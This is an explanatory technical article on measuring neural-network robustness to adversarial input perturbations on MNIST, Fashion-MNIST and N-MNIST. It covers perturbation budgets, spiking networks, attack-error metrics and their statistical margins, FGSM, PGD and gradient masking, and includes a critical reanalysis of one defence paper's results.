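# Measuring the robustness of neural networks to input perturbations on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and N-MNIST

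## The three datasets, the networks and the basic test

The robustness of a neural network is its ability to keep classifying an input correctly when the input changes a little. Some changes are accidental, such as camera noise. Others are chosen by an attacker to cause a mistake, and these do far more damage. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that an attacker can often reduce a classifier with better-than-human accuracy to random guessing. Researchers have proposed many defences, but according to the same paper, most soon proved weaker than their inventors had claimed because they had been poorly tested.

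Many of those tests use small datasets, on which a researcher can train and attack a network quickly. Three such datasets are MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) and N-MNIST (the MNIST digits, filmed by an unusual kind of camera).

### The datasets

MNIST dates from 1994. Its makers took digits from a larger collection written by US Census Bureau employees and high school students, using a process that Yadav and Bottou (2019) later reconstructed in *Cold Case*. The makers shrank each black-and-white digit to fit a 20×20 pixel box, then placed it in a 28×28 image with its centre of gravity in the middle. Shrinking left grey pixels along the edges of the strokes, so each pixel holds a whole number from 0 (no ink) to 255 (full ink). The dataset has ten classes, 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images.

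The first half of the MNIST test set is harder than the second. Yadav and Bottou found that high school students wrote the first 5,001 digits, while 48 Census Bureau employees wrote the other 4,999, which are neat and add little to the total error. The first few hundred images are therefore a harder sample than a random draw from the whole test set.

By 2017 the best networks classified more than 99.7% of MNIST correctly. In *Fashion-MNIST*, Xiao, Rasul and Vollgraf (2017) offered a harder replacement in the same format: 28×28 greyscale images in ten classes, with 60,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. They took product photographs from the website of Zalando, a clothing retailer, trimmed the margins, shrank the longest side to 28 pixels, sharpened the result and inverted the brightness so that the garment stands out against a dark background. Some classes, such as shirt, T-shirt, pullover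 and coat, are hard to tell apart at this size. In their comparison, one support vector machine, a classifier that does not use a neural network, scored 97.3% on MNIST and 89.7% on Fashion-MNIST. A decent classifier may therefore get about one Fashion-MNIST image in ten wrong even without perturbations.

N-MNIST consists of event-camera recordings of the MNIST digits. Each pixel in an event camera works independently and reports only changes in brightness, so a still picture in front of a still camera produces no events. In *Converting Static Image Datasets to Spiking Neuromorphic Datasets Using Saccades*, Orchard, Jayawant and colleagues (2015) therefore moved the camera. They mounted it on two motors, displayed each of the 70,000 MNIST digits on a monitor and swept the camera along the three sides of a triangle, at 100 milliseconds a side. Each recorded event gives the pixel's column and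 row, the time in microseconds and the polarity, meaning whether brightness rose (ON) or fell (OFF). The digit covers 28×28 pixels, but the motion spreads its events over 34×34. An average recording has about 2,084 ON events and 2,088 OFF events.

Descriptions of the timing differ a little. Iyer, Chua and Li (2018), in *Is Neuromorphic MNIST neuromorphic?*, give 105 milliseconds per sweep and a total of 360 after padding. (Whether the timing helps a network recognise the digit is a separate question, and the title hints at their answer.)

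Few networks take the raw list of events. Researchers usually cut the recording into time bins and mark, for each pixel and polarity, whether an event fell in the bin. Iyer and colleagues used bins of one millisecond. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Robust Spiking Neural Network Against Adversarial Perturbation*, used ten time steps, which makes an input of 10 × 2 × 34 × 34 = 23,120 zeros and ones. Some researchers also leave out pixels that produce few events or none, as in *Event-driven eligibility propagation in large sparse networks* (2025). These choices determine how many elements an input has, which matters because some attack limits are a percentage of that number.

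### Adversarial inputs and the perturbation budget

An adversarial input is an input designed to make a network err. To test a network against such inputs, a researcher has to specify what the attacker wants, knows and may change, which together make up the threat model. In most tests on the three datasets, the attacker wants any wrong answer, knows everything about the network (a white-box attack) and may alter the input only slightly.

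"Slightly" needs a number. Take an input x with the correct label y, and a measure D of the distance between two inputs. The attacker looks for an x′ that the network does not classify as y, subject to

D(x, x′) ≤ ε.

The limit ε is called the perturbation budget. A small enough change leaves a 7 looking like a 7, so a network that changes its answer has made a mistake. How much change a given ε allows depends on D, for which there are three common choices.

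The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single pixel. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the attacker may alter all 784 pixels of an MNIST image, each by up to 0.1. The ℓ0 distance is the number of elements that change, regardless of the size of each change. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Shifting every pixel of a 28×28 image by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ distance of 0.1, an ℓ0 distance of 784 and an ℓ2 distance of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8. Turning one black pixel fully white gives a distance of 1 on all three measures. The first change is therefore smaller than the second in ℓ∞ but larger in ℓ0 and ℓ2, so a network that withstands attacks under one kind of budget may fail under another.

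For grey images, researchers mostly use ℓ∞. It doesn't work for binary N-MNIST, because any change to an element is a change of 1, so a budget below 1 allows no changes and a budget of 1 allows any number of them. Liang and colleagues therefore counted changed elements and wrote ε as a fraction of the input's size. If the size covers all ten time steps, ε = 0.0015 is about 35 of the 23,120 elements.

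Some papers keep pixels on the original 0–255 scale, and others divide by 255 to get a 0–1 scale. An ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget converts by the same factor, so ε = 0.1 on the 0–1 scale is 25.5 grey levels on the 0–255 scale, and 8 grey levels are 8/255, or about 0.031. An ℓ0 count needs no conversion. Yadav and Bottou's reconstructed digits are an example of a small perturbation. The typical one differs from its MNIST original by an ℓ∞ distance of 1 and an ℓ2 distance of 8.7 on the 0–255 scale, or 0.004 and 0.034 on the 0–1 scale, and networks score practically the same on both versions.

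Under the usual definition of ε, a pixel may move by up to ε in either direction. Liang and colleagues instead let it range from ε/2 below its value to ε/2 above, so ε is the full width of the interval. If their attack used the same interval, their largest MNIST budget, 0.19, allows a change of up to 0.095 per pixel, which is 24 grey levels rather than the 48 a reader would expect.

### Conventional and spiking networks

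A conventional network processes an image in one pass. Each artificial neuron multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds them up, and applies a simple function to the sum. The result goes to the next layer. The last layer has one neuron per class, and the neuron with the largest output determines the predicted class. During training, an algorithm calculates how much a small change in each weight would raise or lower a measure of error called the loss. It then uses these values, called the gradient, to adjust the weights and reduce the loss. An attacker can use the same method to calculate how a small change in each pixel would affect the loss.

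A spiking network runs over several time steps, and its neurons pass on only spikes, each a one or a zero. The usual model is the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, which keeps a running total called the membrane potential, U. Eshraghian, Ward and colleagues (2021), in *Training Spiking Neural Networks Using Lessons From Deep Learning*, write the update as

U(t) = β·U(t−1) + W·X(t) − θ·S(t−1),

where X(t) is the input at step t, W its weight, β a decay factor between 0 and 1, and θ the firing threshold. The output S(t) is 1 if U(t) exceeds θ, and 0 otherwise. The first term is the leak, the second the new input, and the third takes θ off the potential after a spike.

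Suppose β = 0.9, θ = 1 and the weighted input is 0.5 at every step. The potential rises from 0.5 to 0.95 and then to 1.355, and the neuron fires. At the fourth step the potential is 0.9 × 1.355 + 0.5 − 1, or about 0.72, and the neuron fires again at the fifth. Liang and colleagues used a variant that resets the potential to zero after a spike, and they set both the decay factor and the threshold to 0.25. The potential therefore decays quickly, and if a neuron doesn't fire, only a sixteenth of its potential remains after two steps.

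The firing rule is a problem for gradient-based training. The output is a step function of the potential, 0 up to the threshold and 1 beyond it. Neftci, Mostafa and Zenke (2019) explain in *Surrogate Gradient Learning in Spiking Neural Networks* that the derivative of this function is zero everywhere except at the threshold, where it is not properly defined. Training algorithms multiply the derivatives of successive layers, so a single zero makes the whole product zero.

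The standard remedy is a surrogate gradient. The network still fires in zeros and ones, but the gradient calculation pretends that the step was a smooth slope. Qayyum, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *Biologically-Inspired Spike Encoding and Optimization for Spiking Neural Networks*, for instance, use

k / (1 + k·|U − θ|)², with k = 25,

which equals 25 at the threshold and has dropped to about 2 when the potential is 0.1 away from it. Attackers borrow the trick too. Their gradients are then approximations, and an attack may miss an adversarial input because the stand-in slope pointed the wrong way.

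N-MNIST recordings can be fed into a spiking network almost unchanged, but grey images must first be converted to spikes. The standard method is rate encoding, in which each pixel spikes at each time step with probability equal to its brightness on a 0–1 scale. A pixel with grey value 204 has brightness 0.8, so it spikes eight times in ten steps on average. If an attacker brightens it by 0.1, the network receives one more spike in ten steps on average. Eshraghian and colleagues note that researchers can also skip the encoding and feed in the pixel values directly at every step. The network predicts the class whose output neuron spikes most often.

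Rate encoding makes the network's answer partly random, since the same image produces different spikes each time, but its accuracy on unmodified images can still be close to a conventional network's. The fully connected spiking network of Liang and colleagues, in which every neuron feeds every neuron of the next layer, classified 98.45% of MNIST and 87.58% of Fashion-MNIST correctly. Four years later, Qayyum and colleagues reached a similar 87.37% on Fashion-MNIST with a narrower network and 25 time steps, and 88.13% when they trained a separate threshold for each neuron.

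### The basic test

In the basic test, a researcher trains an ordinary network, runs it on unmodified test inputs and records the share it gets wrong, called the clean error. An attack then searches within ε of each input for a version that the network misclassifies. The share of inputs that end up wrong is the attack error. It includes inputs that were wrong from the start, because leaving an input unchanged is also within ε. The researcher then repeats these steps for the defended network. A white-box attack has to run a new search against the defended network itself, because the images that fooled the first network would be a poor measure of the second network's robustness.

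Liang and colleagues ran such a test on 300 inputs from each dataset. Their defence was a special form of training, and they chose four budgets that would push the undefended network's attack error to roughly 20, 30, 40 and 50%. For MNIST and a convolutional network (one that slides small filters across the image) they obtained these figures:

| ε, as the paper defines it | Clean error, undefended | Attack error, undefended | Clean error, defended | Attack error, defended |
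|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 0.3% | 18.7% | 3.7% | 8.3% |
| 0.14 | 0.3% | 29.0% | 4.0% | 9.0% |
| 0.17 | 0.3% | 40.7% | 3.3% | 10.7% |
| 0.19 | 0.3% | 50.7% | 4.0% | 13.0% |

At the largest budget, the undefended network misread one of the 300 digits before the attack and 152 after it. The defended network misread 12 before and 39 after. The defense therefore lowered error under attack by 37.7 percentage points and clean accuracy by 3.7 points, the two figures given in the paper's summary.

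The defended network's clean error varies between 3.3% and 4.0% across the rows of the table, although ε is not used in a test on unmodified images. Liang and colleagues attribute such variation to the random spikes. The sample size of 300 adds a larger uncertainty. Yadav and Bottou calculate 95% error bars as 2√(p(1−p)/n) for an error rate p on n inputs. By this formula, the 13.0% has a margin of about ±3.9 percentage points, which would fall to ±0.7 with the full 10,000 test images.

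The true worst-case error is the share of inputs for which the network misclassifies at least one version within ε. Nobody can find it by trying every version, and more test images would not help. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, each pixel of an MNIST image has at least 26 permitted grey values, so the 784 pixels allow more than 10^1,000 versions of the image. Researchers therefore have to bound the error from below or above.

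An attack approaches it from below. When it succeeds, it has produced an actual image that fools the network, so that input certainly belongs in the worst-case count. When it fails, there may be no such image, or the search may have missed it. A certificate works from the other side. It is a mathematical proof that no permitted change can alter the network's correct answer, for example by computing upper and lower limits for every neuron, layer by layer. Inputs with a proof are safe. The rest make up the certified error, and some of them may be safe as well, because the limits are looser than they need to be. Hence

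attack error ≤ true worst-case error ≤ certified error.

If an attack breaks 30 of 100 inputs and a proof shows that 55 are robust, the true share of breakable inputs is between 30% and 45%, with 15 inputs undecided. A better attack can raise the lower bound and a tighter proof can reduce the upper bound, even if the network stays the same.

The ordering holds only if both figures refer to the same network, the same inputs and the same budget under the same measure. It also assumes that the network always gives the same answer to the same input, which is not true of a rate-encoded spiking network. An attack on such a network can succeed because of an unlucky random draw of spikes. The randomness is a bigger problem for proofs. Liang and colleagues concede that random encoding can in principle turn a grey image into any pattern of spikes, and that the limits they compute for such images therefore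 guarantee nothing.

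## What attack-error reduction and clean-accuracy loss mean

Liang and colleagues summarize their results in their abstract as a "maximum 37.7% attack error reduction with 3.7% original accuracy loss". Both numbers come from the last row of the table above, which covers the convolutional network on MNIST at ε = 0.190.

A reader could take the line to mean that the defence removed 37.7% of the errors, which would have left an attack error of 31.6%. In fact attack error fell from 50.7% to 13.0%, a difference of 37.7 percentage points. As a share of the original 50.7 it is 74%. Write C₀ and A₀ for the undefended network's clean error and attack error, and C₁ and A₁ for the defended network's. Then

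attack-error reduction R = A₀ − A₁

relative reduction = R / A₀

clean-accuracy loss L = C₁ − C₀.

The 3.7 is also a difference in percentage points. It is small compared with the original accuracy of 99.7% but large compared with the original error rate of 0.3%. When accuracy falls to 96.0%, the network misclassifies twelve digits in 300 instead of about one.

### The best of 24 settings

Liang and colleagues tested two networks on each of three datasets, at four budgets each, which makes 24 settings. The headline is the largest reduction among them, and the average is 16.8 points. For the convolutional networks, the largest budget on each dataset gave these results:

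| Dataset | ε | Attack error | Reduction, points | Relative reduction | Clean error | Clean-accuracy loss, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.190 | 50.7% → 13.0% | 37.7 | 74% | 0.3% → 4.0% | 3.7 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.100 | 52.3% → 34.3% | 18.0 | 34% | 10.3% → 16.7% | 6.4 |
| N-MNIST | 0.0015 | 49.0% → 12.0% | 37.0 | 76% | 1.3% → 4.3% | 3.0 |

On Fashion-MNIST, the defence reduced attack error about half as much as on MNIST and lost nearly twice as much clean accuracy. The N-MNIST result is as good as the headline one. Its absolute reduction is 0.7 points smaller, or two inputs out of 300, but it is better on relative reduction and clean accuracy. A reader who cares most about clean accuracy might prefer another setting, the fully connected network on N-MNIST at ε = 0.0014. There, the defence reduced attack error from 48.7% to 18.3% and left clean error at 3.7%.

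The paper came out as a preprint in April 2022 and later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, with the same headline figures. The largest loss of clean accuracy in the conference version was 8.0 points, for the convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.040, where clean error rose from 10.0% to 18.0%. The table above does not include this setting.

The same row contains a misprint. Attack error rose from 19.7% to 22.0%, or 2.3 points, but the printed change is +0.3. Either the change is wrong or the 22.0 should be 20.0. In both cases, the defended network did slightly worse under attack, although Liang and colleagues write that their training made the networks harder to attack in all cases.

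The budgets in the table differ because Liang and colleagues chose them separately for each dataset and network, to reach the same four levels of undefended attack error. This is a sensible way to study one network, because differences are hard to see when an attack causes errors on almost no inputs or almost all of them. But rows with similar undefended errors don't have similar perturbations. The MNIST attack in the table can change each pixel by almost twice as much as the Fashion-MNIST attack. At nearly equal budgets, the undefended fully connected network had an attack error of 19.3% on MNIST (ε = 0.104) and 41.3% on Fashion-MNIST (ε = 0.100). Clean error accounts for about half of that gap. The N-MNIST budget is a share of changed elements, so it can't be compared with the other two.

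The choice of budget also limits how large the reduction can be. If the defended network always gives the same output for the same input, its attack error can't be lower than its clean error, so R is at most A₀ − C₁. For the MNIST convolutional network, this maximum is 15.0 points at the smallest budget and 46.7 at the largest, and the defence achieved reductions of 10.4 and 37.7. The reduction therefore grew partly because the stronger attack caused more errors in the undefended network for the defence to prevent.

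R can't keep growing with the attack budget, though. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker who may change every pixel by 0.5 in either direction can turn any image into a plain grey square. No network can then do better than guess, and with ten equally common classes a guess is wrong 90% of the time. R must therefore peak and start to fall somewhere between the budgets that Liang and colleagues tested and that extreme, so their "maximum" is only the maximum over the budgets they tested.

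The clean-accuracy loss depends on how strongly the researchers train for robustness, not on the attack. The training method has its own ε, and Liang and colleagues found that a larger one lowered clean accuracy more. They chose 0.12 for MNIST, 0.01 and 0.005 for the two Fashion-MNIST networks and 0.005 for N-MNIST, after looking at clean accuracy and the error bounds from training. A different training ε would have produced a different attack-error reduction and clean-accuracy loss. A fuller test would train each defended network at several values of ε, attack every version, and compare the reduction in attack error with the loss in clean accuracy.

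### How much of the difference could be chance

The formula for the 95% margin of a single error rate extends to the difference between two. If the measurements are independent, the margin is

2√( p₁(1−p₁)/n + p₂(1−p₂)/n ).

With p₁ = 0.507, p₂ = 0.130 and n = 300, this comes to 7.0 points, so the 37.7-point reduction could be anywhere from about 31 to 45 points. The effect is large across that range, but the estimate is not precise enough to justify the decimal place.

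Clean-accuracy loss has a larger margin of error relative to its size than attack-error reduction does. By the same formula, the loss is 3.7 ± 2.4 points on MNIST, 6.4 ± 5.6 on Fashion-MNIST and 3.0 ± 2.7 on N-MNIST, all barely distinguishable from zero. The formula is only rough when the undefended network makes one error in 300. Measuring clean error on all 10,000 test images would reduce the MNIST margin to about ±0.4, and would take very little time because it requires no attack.

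Both networks apparently received the same 300 inputs, so the two measurements are not independent. The margin of error on the reduction therefore depends on how many inputs fooled one network but not the other. If all 39 digits that fooled the defended network are among the 152 that fooled the undefended one, the margin shrinks to ±5.6 points. If the two groups overlap as little as possible, it grows to about ±8 points. The overlap can't be determined from the totals alone.

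For five of the 24 settings, the change in attack error is smaller than its margin:

| Dataset and network | ε | Attack error | Change, points | Margin, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.104 | 19.3% → 16.6% | −2.7 | ±6.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 0.040 | 20.7% → 20.0% | −0.7 | ±6.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | 0.070 | 29.7% → 24.0% | −5.7 | ±7.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 0.040 | 19.7% → 22.0% | +2.3 | ±6.6 |
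| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional | 0.060 | 28.3% → 23.0% | −5.3 | ±7.1 |

Four of these are Fashion-MNIST settings, half of those tested on that dataset. An input-by-input comparison might still show that the reductions of 5.7 and 5.3 points are real. Without one, a researcher would need about 1,600 inputs to tell a reduction of 2.7 points from zero at these error rates. The table also includes the row with the misprint, so the table is equally poor evidence that the defence does harm and that it helps in all cases.

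Picking the largest of the 24 reductions also biases the result upward, because each reduction depends partly on chance and the largest probably benefited from it. The largest reduction was on MNIST, by a margin of two inputs, and a different sample of 300 could easily have made the N-MNIST reduction the largest.

The sample may also differ from the full test set. Liang and colleagues report an accuracy of 98.30% for their undefended fully connected network on N-MNIST, an error of 1.7%. On the 300 inputs they attacked, the error was 3.7%, or eleven mistakes instead of the expected five. On MNIST, the same type of network had a lower error on the sample (0.3%) than overall (1.55%). Both gaps could be due to chance in sampling. Liang and colleagues don't explain how they picked the 300 inputs.

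These margins don't cover variation between training runs. Two networks with the same design and training data end up with different weights if they start from different random values. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning*, Lin and Sengupta (2025) trained each network five times and averaged the results. For their spiking networks on MNIST, the standard deviation of clean accuracy was between 0.02 and 0.15 points, far less than the sampling margins above. Attack error may vary more. Liang and colleagues note that their robust training fluctuated a lot for the convolutional networks on Fashion-MNIST and N-MNIST, so a second run might have given a noticeably different network.

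Even with more inputs and training runs, attack-error reduction could overstate or understate the true reduction in worst-case error, because each attack error is only a lower bound on the worst-case error. Suppose a better attack raised the MNIST errors from 50.7% to 60% for the undefended network and from 13% to 40% for the defended one. The reduction would shrink from 37.7 points to 20. If the better attack instead broke many more inputs on the undefended network only, the reduction would grow. Researchers usually worry about the reduction being overstated, since the standard attacks were developed on ordinary networks and a defence may interfere with them.

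One partial remedy is to run several attacks and combine them input by input. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting an input as broken if any of the attacks breaks it:

A = (1/n) · Σᵢ maxₐ [ f(a(xᵢ)) ≠ yᵢ ],

where a(xᵢ) is the version of input i that attack a produces, f is the network's answer, and the bracket is 1 if the answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Say one attack breaks inputs 1 to 30 out of 100 and another breaks inputs 21 to 50. Each has an attack error of 30%, but an attacker who can use both breaks 50%. Reporting only the stronger attack would miss 20 inputs.

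### Other ways to score the same test

Attack success rate looks only at inputs that the network classified correctly to begin with, and measures the share of them that the attack turns into errors. If every initially wrong input stays wrong, it is

S = (A − C) / (1 − C).

The attack turned 151 of the undefended MNIST network's 299 correct answers into errors, a success rate (S) of 50.5%. For the defended network, it was 27 of 288, or 9.4%. S therefore fell by 41.1 points, while the attack-error reduction was 37.7 points. Both figures come from the same networks and answers, but the defence looks better when measured by S because S excludes the twelve digits the defended network got wrong before the attack.

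The effect is larger on Fashion-MNIST, where the defended network lost more clean accuracy. Success rate fell by 25.6 points, from 46.8% to 21.2%, while attack error fell by only 18.0 points. Success rate can also be misleading, as in the misprinted row, where it fell from 10.7% to 4.9% even though the defended network made more mistakes than the undefended one, both without an attack and with one (2.3 points more). A network that answered "7" to every image would have an attack success rate of zero, because its answer would never change, but about 90% of its answers would be wrong.

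According to Carlini and colleagues, papers differ on whether an input must be classified correctly before an altered version of it counts as adversarial. A reader who knows the clean error C can convert between the attack's success rate on correctly classified inputs, S, and the error under attack on all inputs, A, using A = C + S(1 − C). For the defended MNIST network, A is 4.0% + 0.094 × 96.0%, or 13.0%.

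(For rate-encoded spiking networks the conversion is approximate. The random spikes may make the network misread an image in the clean test and read it correctly in the attack test.)

Lin and Sengupta use the drop in accuracy divided by clean accuracy:

(clean accuracy − accuracy under attack) / clean accuracy.

This fraction is again (A − C) / (1 − C), because clean accuracy is 1 − C and accuracy under attack is 1 − A. It equals the attack success rate as long as the attack doesn't correct any of the network's initial mistakes. It also favours networks with low clean accuracy in the same way. On MNIST this hardly matters for their feedforward spiking networks, whose clean accuracies range from 97.94% to 99.31%. But on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images, their networks' clean accuracies ranged from 63.20% to 74.50%. If an attack left both the least and the most accurate of those networks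 with an error of 60%, the loss would be 37% for the less accurate network and 46% for the more accurate one.

Other researchers score a network against a baseline. Huang, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *Flexible and Scalable Deep Dendritic Spiking Neural Networks with Multiple Nonlinear Branching*, tested spiking networks whose neurons have several input branches. They attacked these on Fashion-MNIST at several budgets and summarised the errors as the relative mean adversarial error, or rmAE, with an ordinary spiking network as the baseline. They modelled it on a measure for noisy and blurred images that compares how much each network's error rises above its clean error. On that pattern it would be

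rmAE = Σ (A(ε) − C) / Σ (A_base(ε) − C_base),

with both sums over the tested budgets. A value of 1 means that attacks raise the network's error as much as the baseline's, and lower is better. Their best network scored 0.7215.

With the undefended network as the baseline, the formula gives the convolutional networks of Liang and colleagues scores of 0.19 on MNIST, 0.36 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.17 on N-MNIST. N-MNIST scores better than MNIST, as it did on relative reduction. The Fashion-MNIST score looks good for a defence with one result that went in the wrong direction and another too small to distinguish from zero. Subtracting each network's own clean error again improves the score.

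Huang and colleagues' tests with corrupted event-camera recordings of gestures include an example of this. One network scored 0.502 on the relative measure, meaning its error rose about half as much as the baseline's. But it scored 1.061 on a companion measure that compares total errors, so it made slightly more mistakes on corrupted recordings than the baseline did. Relative scores also can't be compared between papers that use different baselines, because the scores are divided by different numbers.

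One can also turn the test around. Instead of fixing a budget and counting errors, the researcher finds the smallest change that fools the network on each input,

d(x) = min { D(x, x′) : f(x′) ≠ y },

and reports the mean or median over all inputs. An input that is wrong from the start has d = 0. An attack can only give an upper limit on d, since a smaller change might exist that it didn't find. Carlini and colleagues recommend this measure for attacks without a budget, which ought to succeed every time. They also give a ceiling for MNIST. The median ℓ2 distance from a digit to the most similar image with a different label is less than 9 on the 0–1 scale, so a claim of a larger median must be wrong.

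Attack error at budget ε is the share of inputs for which d(x), the smallest perturbation that causes an error, is at most ε. The median of d(x) is therefore the ε at which attack error reaches 50%. For the undefended convolutional networks of Liang and colleagues, this is about 0.19 on MNIST, 0.096 on Fashion-MNIST and just over 0.0015 on N-MNIST. For the defended networks, the median is larger than any budget they tested, so the defence increased it by an amount that can't be determined from their results.

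A plot of error against ε shows most of these measures. Each network's curve starts at its clean error when ε = 0 and rises to 100% as the budget grows. R is the height of the undefended curve above the defended one at the chosen budget, and L is the height of the defended curve above the undefended one at ε = 0. For the convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, the defended curve starts about seven points above the undefended one, is still 2.3 points above it at ε = 0.040, and is 5.3 points below it at ε = 0.060. A straight line between the last two gaps puts the crossing at about ε = 0.046, although both gaps are within the sampling margin. Below the crossing, the defended network makes more mistakes than the undefended one even if every input is attacked.

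The curve also helps check the attack itself. Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to increase the budget ε until the attack succeeds on every input, and to suspect the attack if its success rate drops as the budget grows. In Liang and colleagues' results, attack error rises or stays level with ε for every network. But none of the curves rises much above 50%, so there is no evidence that the attack would have broken the defended networks even at a budget where no defence could work.

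### When a defence lowers total error

A defence that loses clean accuracy makes things worse if nobody attacks. How common must attacks be before it pays? Let q be the share of inputs that an attacker modifies, and assume that the attacker picks them at random. The total error is (1 − q)C₀ + qA₀ without the defence and (1 − q)C₁ + qA₁ with it. The defence lowers the total if the errors it prevents on attacked inputs outnumber those it adds on the rest, so that qR > (1 − q)L, or

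q > L / (L + R).

For the three convolutional networks at their largest budgets, the break-even share is about 9% on MNIST (3.7 / 41.4), 26% on Fashion-MNIST (6.4 / 24.4) and 7.5% on N-MNIST (3.0 / 40.0).

If an attacker modifies 50 of 1,000 MNIST digits, the undefended network misclassifies about 28 of the 1,000 and the defended network about 45. If the attacker modifies 200, the undefended network misclassifies about 104 and the defended network about 58.

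These shares are rough because L is small and poorly measured. Within the margins of L and R, the MNIST figure could be anywhere from 3% to 16%. A stronger attack that narrowed the gap between the two networks would raise it further.

The calculation also treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a mistake on an attacked input is k times as harmful as an ordinary one, the condition becomes q > L / (L + kR). With k = 10, the break-even share falls to about 1% on MNIST and 3.4% on Fashion-MNIST. Carlini and colleagues argue the opposite case, without numbers, that any loss of clean accuracy may be too much where attacks are very unlikely and the mistakes they cause do little harm.

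The break-even share, the share of modified inputs above which the defence reduces total error, also depends on the attacker's budget. For the convolutional network on MNIST, it is 25% at ε = 0.120, the smallest budget, where the defence prevents fewer errors than at larger budgets. For the convolutional network on Fashion-MNIST, it is 57% at ε = 0.060. At ε = 0.040, the printed error rates imply that the defence raises that network's total error however many inputs the attacker modifies. For the fully connected network on N-MNIST, which showed no loss of clean accuracy, any attacks are enough to justify the defence.

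## Attack tests on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST images

A low error rate under attack may only mean that the attack was weak, and published image defences were often tested with weak attacks. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count over thirty peer-reviewed defences that later analysis showed to be ineffective. To judge a reported error rate, readers therefore need to know how the attacks work and how they fail.

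### The standard attacks

The standard attacks adjust the pixels of an image x, with correct label y, to increase the network's loss L(x, y).

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x, y)).

For each pixel, the gradient ∇L gives the rate at which the loss rises as the pixel gets brighter. The sign function reduces each rate to +1 or −1 (or 0 if the rate is zero), so each pixel with a nonzero rate moves by the full ε in the direction that raises the loss. Pixel values that leave the 0–1 range are clipped to 0 or 1.

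For example, a linear classifier for two-pixel images might compute s = 2x₁ − 3x₂ and predict A if s is positive and B otherwise. The image (0.6, 0.3) has the label A and a score of 0.3, so the classifier is correct. With the loss L = log(1 + e^(−s)), the gradient is −(2, −3) / (1 + e^s), or about (−0.85, 1.28), and its signs are −1 and +1. At ε = 0.1, the attack darkens the first pixel and brightens the second, giving (0.5, 0.4). The score is now 1.0 − 1.2 = −0.2, so the classifier predicts B.

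The score fell by ε times the sum of the weights' sizes, 0.1 × (2 + 3) = 0.5. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the same ε could lower the score by 7.84 even if each weight had a size of only 0.1.

For a linear classifier, no other attack within the same ℓ∞ budget can do better, because the gradient points the same way everywhere. In a neural network the gradient changes from place to place, and a direction that raises the loss at the original image may lower it a short distance away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recalculates the gradient after each one:

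xᵢ₊₁ = Proj(xᵢ + α · sign(∇L(xᵢ, y))).

Here α is the step size, and Proj moves any pixel outside the budget back to the nearest permitted value. With ε = 0.1 and α = 0.04, a pixel that starts at 0.50 and keeps brightening goes to 0.54, 0.58 and then 0.60, because 0.62 is outside the budget. The attack usually starts from a random point within the budget. Researchers can also run it from several random points, called restarts, and count an image as broken if any run succeeds.

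Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, ran both attacks on a small undefended convolutional network trained on MNIST:

| ε | Attack error, FGSM | Attack error, PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 0.02 | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| 0.05 | 5.0% | 6.1% |
| 0.10 | 15.4% | 24.9% |
| 0.15 | 39.8% | 67.5% |
| 0.20 | 72.1% | 94.0% |
| 0.30 | 98.3% | 99.6% |

Testing with FGSM alone at ε = 0.15 would have underestimated the attack error by 28 percentage points. The two attacks give similar error rates only when the perturbation budget is too small to cause many errors or so large that almost every image is misclassified.

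Even this PGD attack could have been stronger. It took 20 steps of 0.01, so a pixel could move at most 0.20 from its random starting point. The permitted range is up to 2ε wide, which is 0.30 at ε = 0.15 and 0.60 at ε = 0.30, so a grey pixel that started at one end could not reach the other. Hummel and colleagues repeated the attack at ε = 0.15 from five random starts, and the total hardly changed between runs. But they reported the runs separately, so an image that was classified correctly after one start and misclassified after another still counted as correct in the first run.

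Some attacks search for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, rather than the most damaging change within a size limit. The Carlini–Wagner attack maximises L(x′, y) − λ·‖x′ − x‖, where the second term penalises the size of the change, and tries different values of λ to find the smallest change that succeeds.

AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein published in 2020, combines four attacks so that researchers need not choose step sizes by hand. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and differ in the loss they use. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change to the image that causes a mistake. The fourth, the Square Attack, uses no gradients, so it can succeed on a network whose gradients are useless to an attacker. It tries random changes to square patches of the image and uses only the network's class scores to decide which changes bring the network closer to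 a mistake and should be kept.

### How gradients go missing

Defensive distillation, an early defence that Papernot and colleagues proposed in 2016, seemed to work very well on MNIST. It trains a network to be extremely confident in its answers, and this confidence disables the usual attack.

A network first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits z into probabilities:

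pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ).

The usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log p_y, where y is the correct class. Its derivative is pᵢ for the logit of a wrong class and p_y − 1 for the logit of the correct one. If the correct class's logit is 200 higher than all the others, the wrong classes have probabilities of about 10^(−87). This is too small for the 32-bit numbers that networks normally use, so the computer stores zeros, p_y becomes exactly 1, and every derivative is zero. PGD uses the sign of the gradient for its step, which is then also zero, so the image doesn't change.

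In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) rebuilt this defence and attacked it on 100 MNIST images with 50 steps of PGD. The network still classified 95% of them correctly. When they changed the attack to use the logits directly, skipping the conversion to probabilities, accuracy fell to 1%. The defence had made adversarial images harder to find without removing them, which is called gradient masking.

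Pintor and colleagues give the budget for this test as 0.3 in one place and 0.5 in another. If it was 0.5, the 95% result alone should have raised suspicion, because an attacker with that budget can turn every digit into the same grey square.

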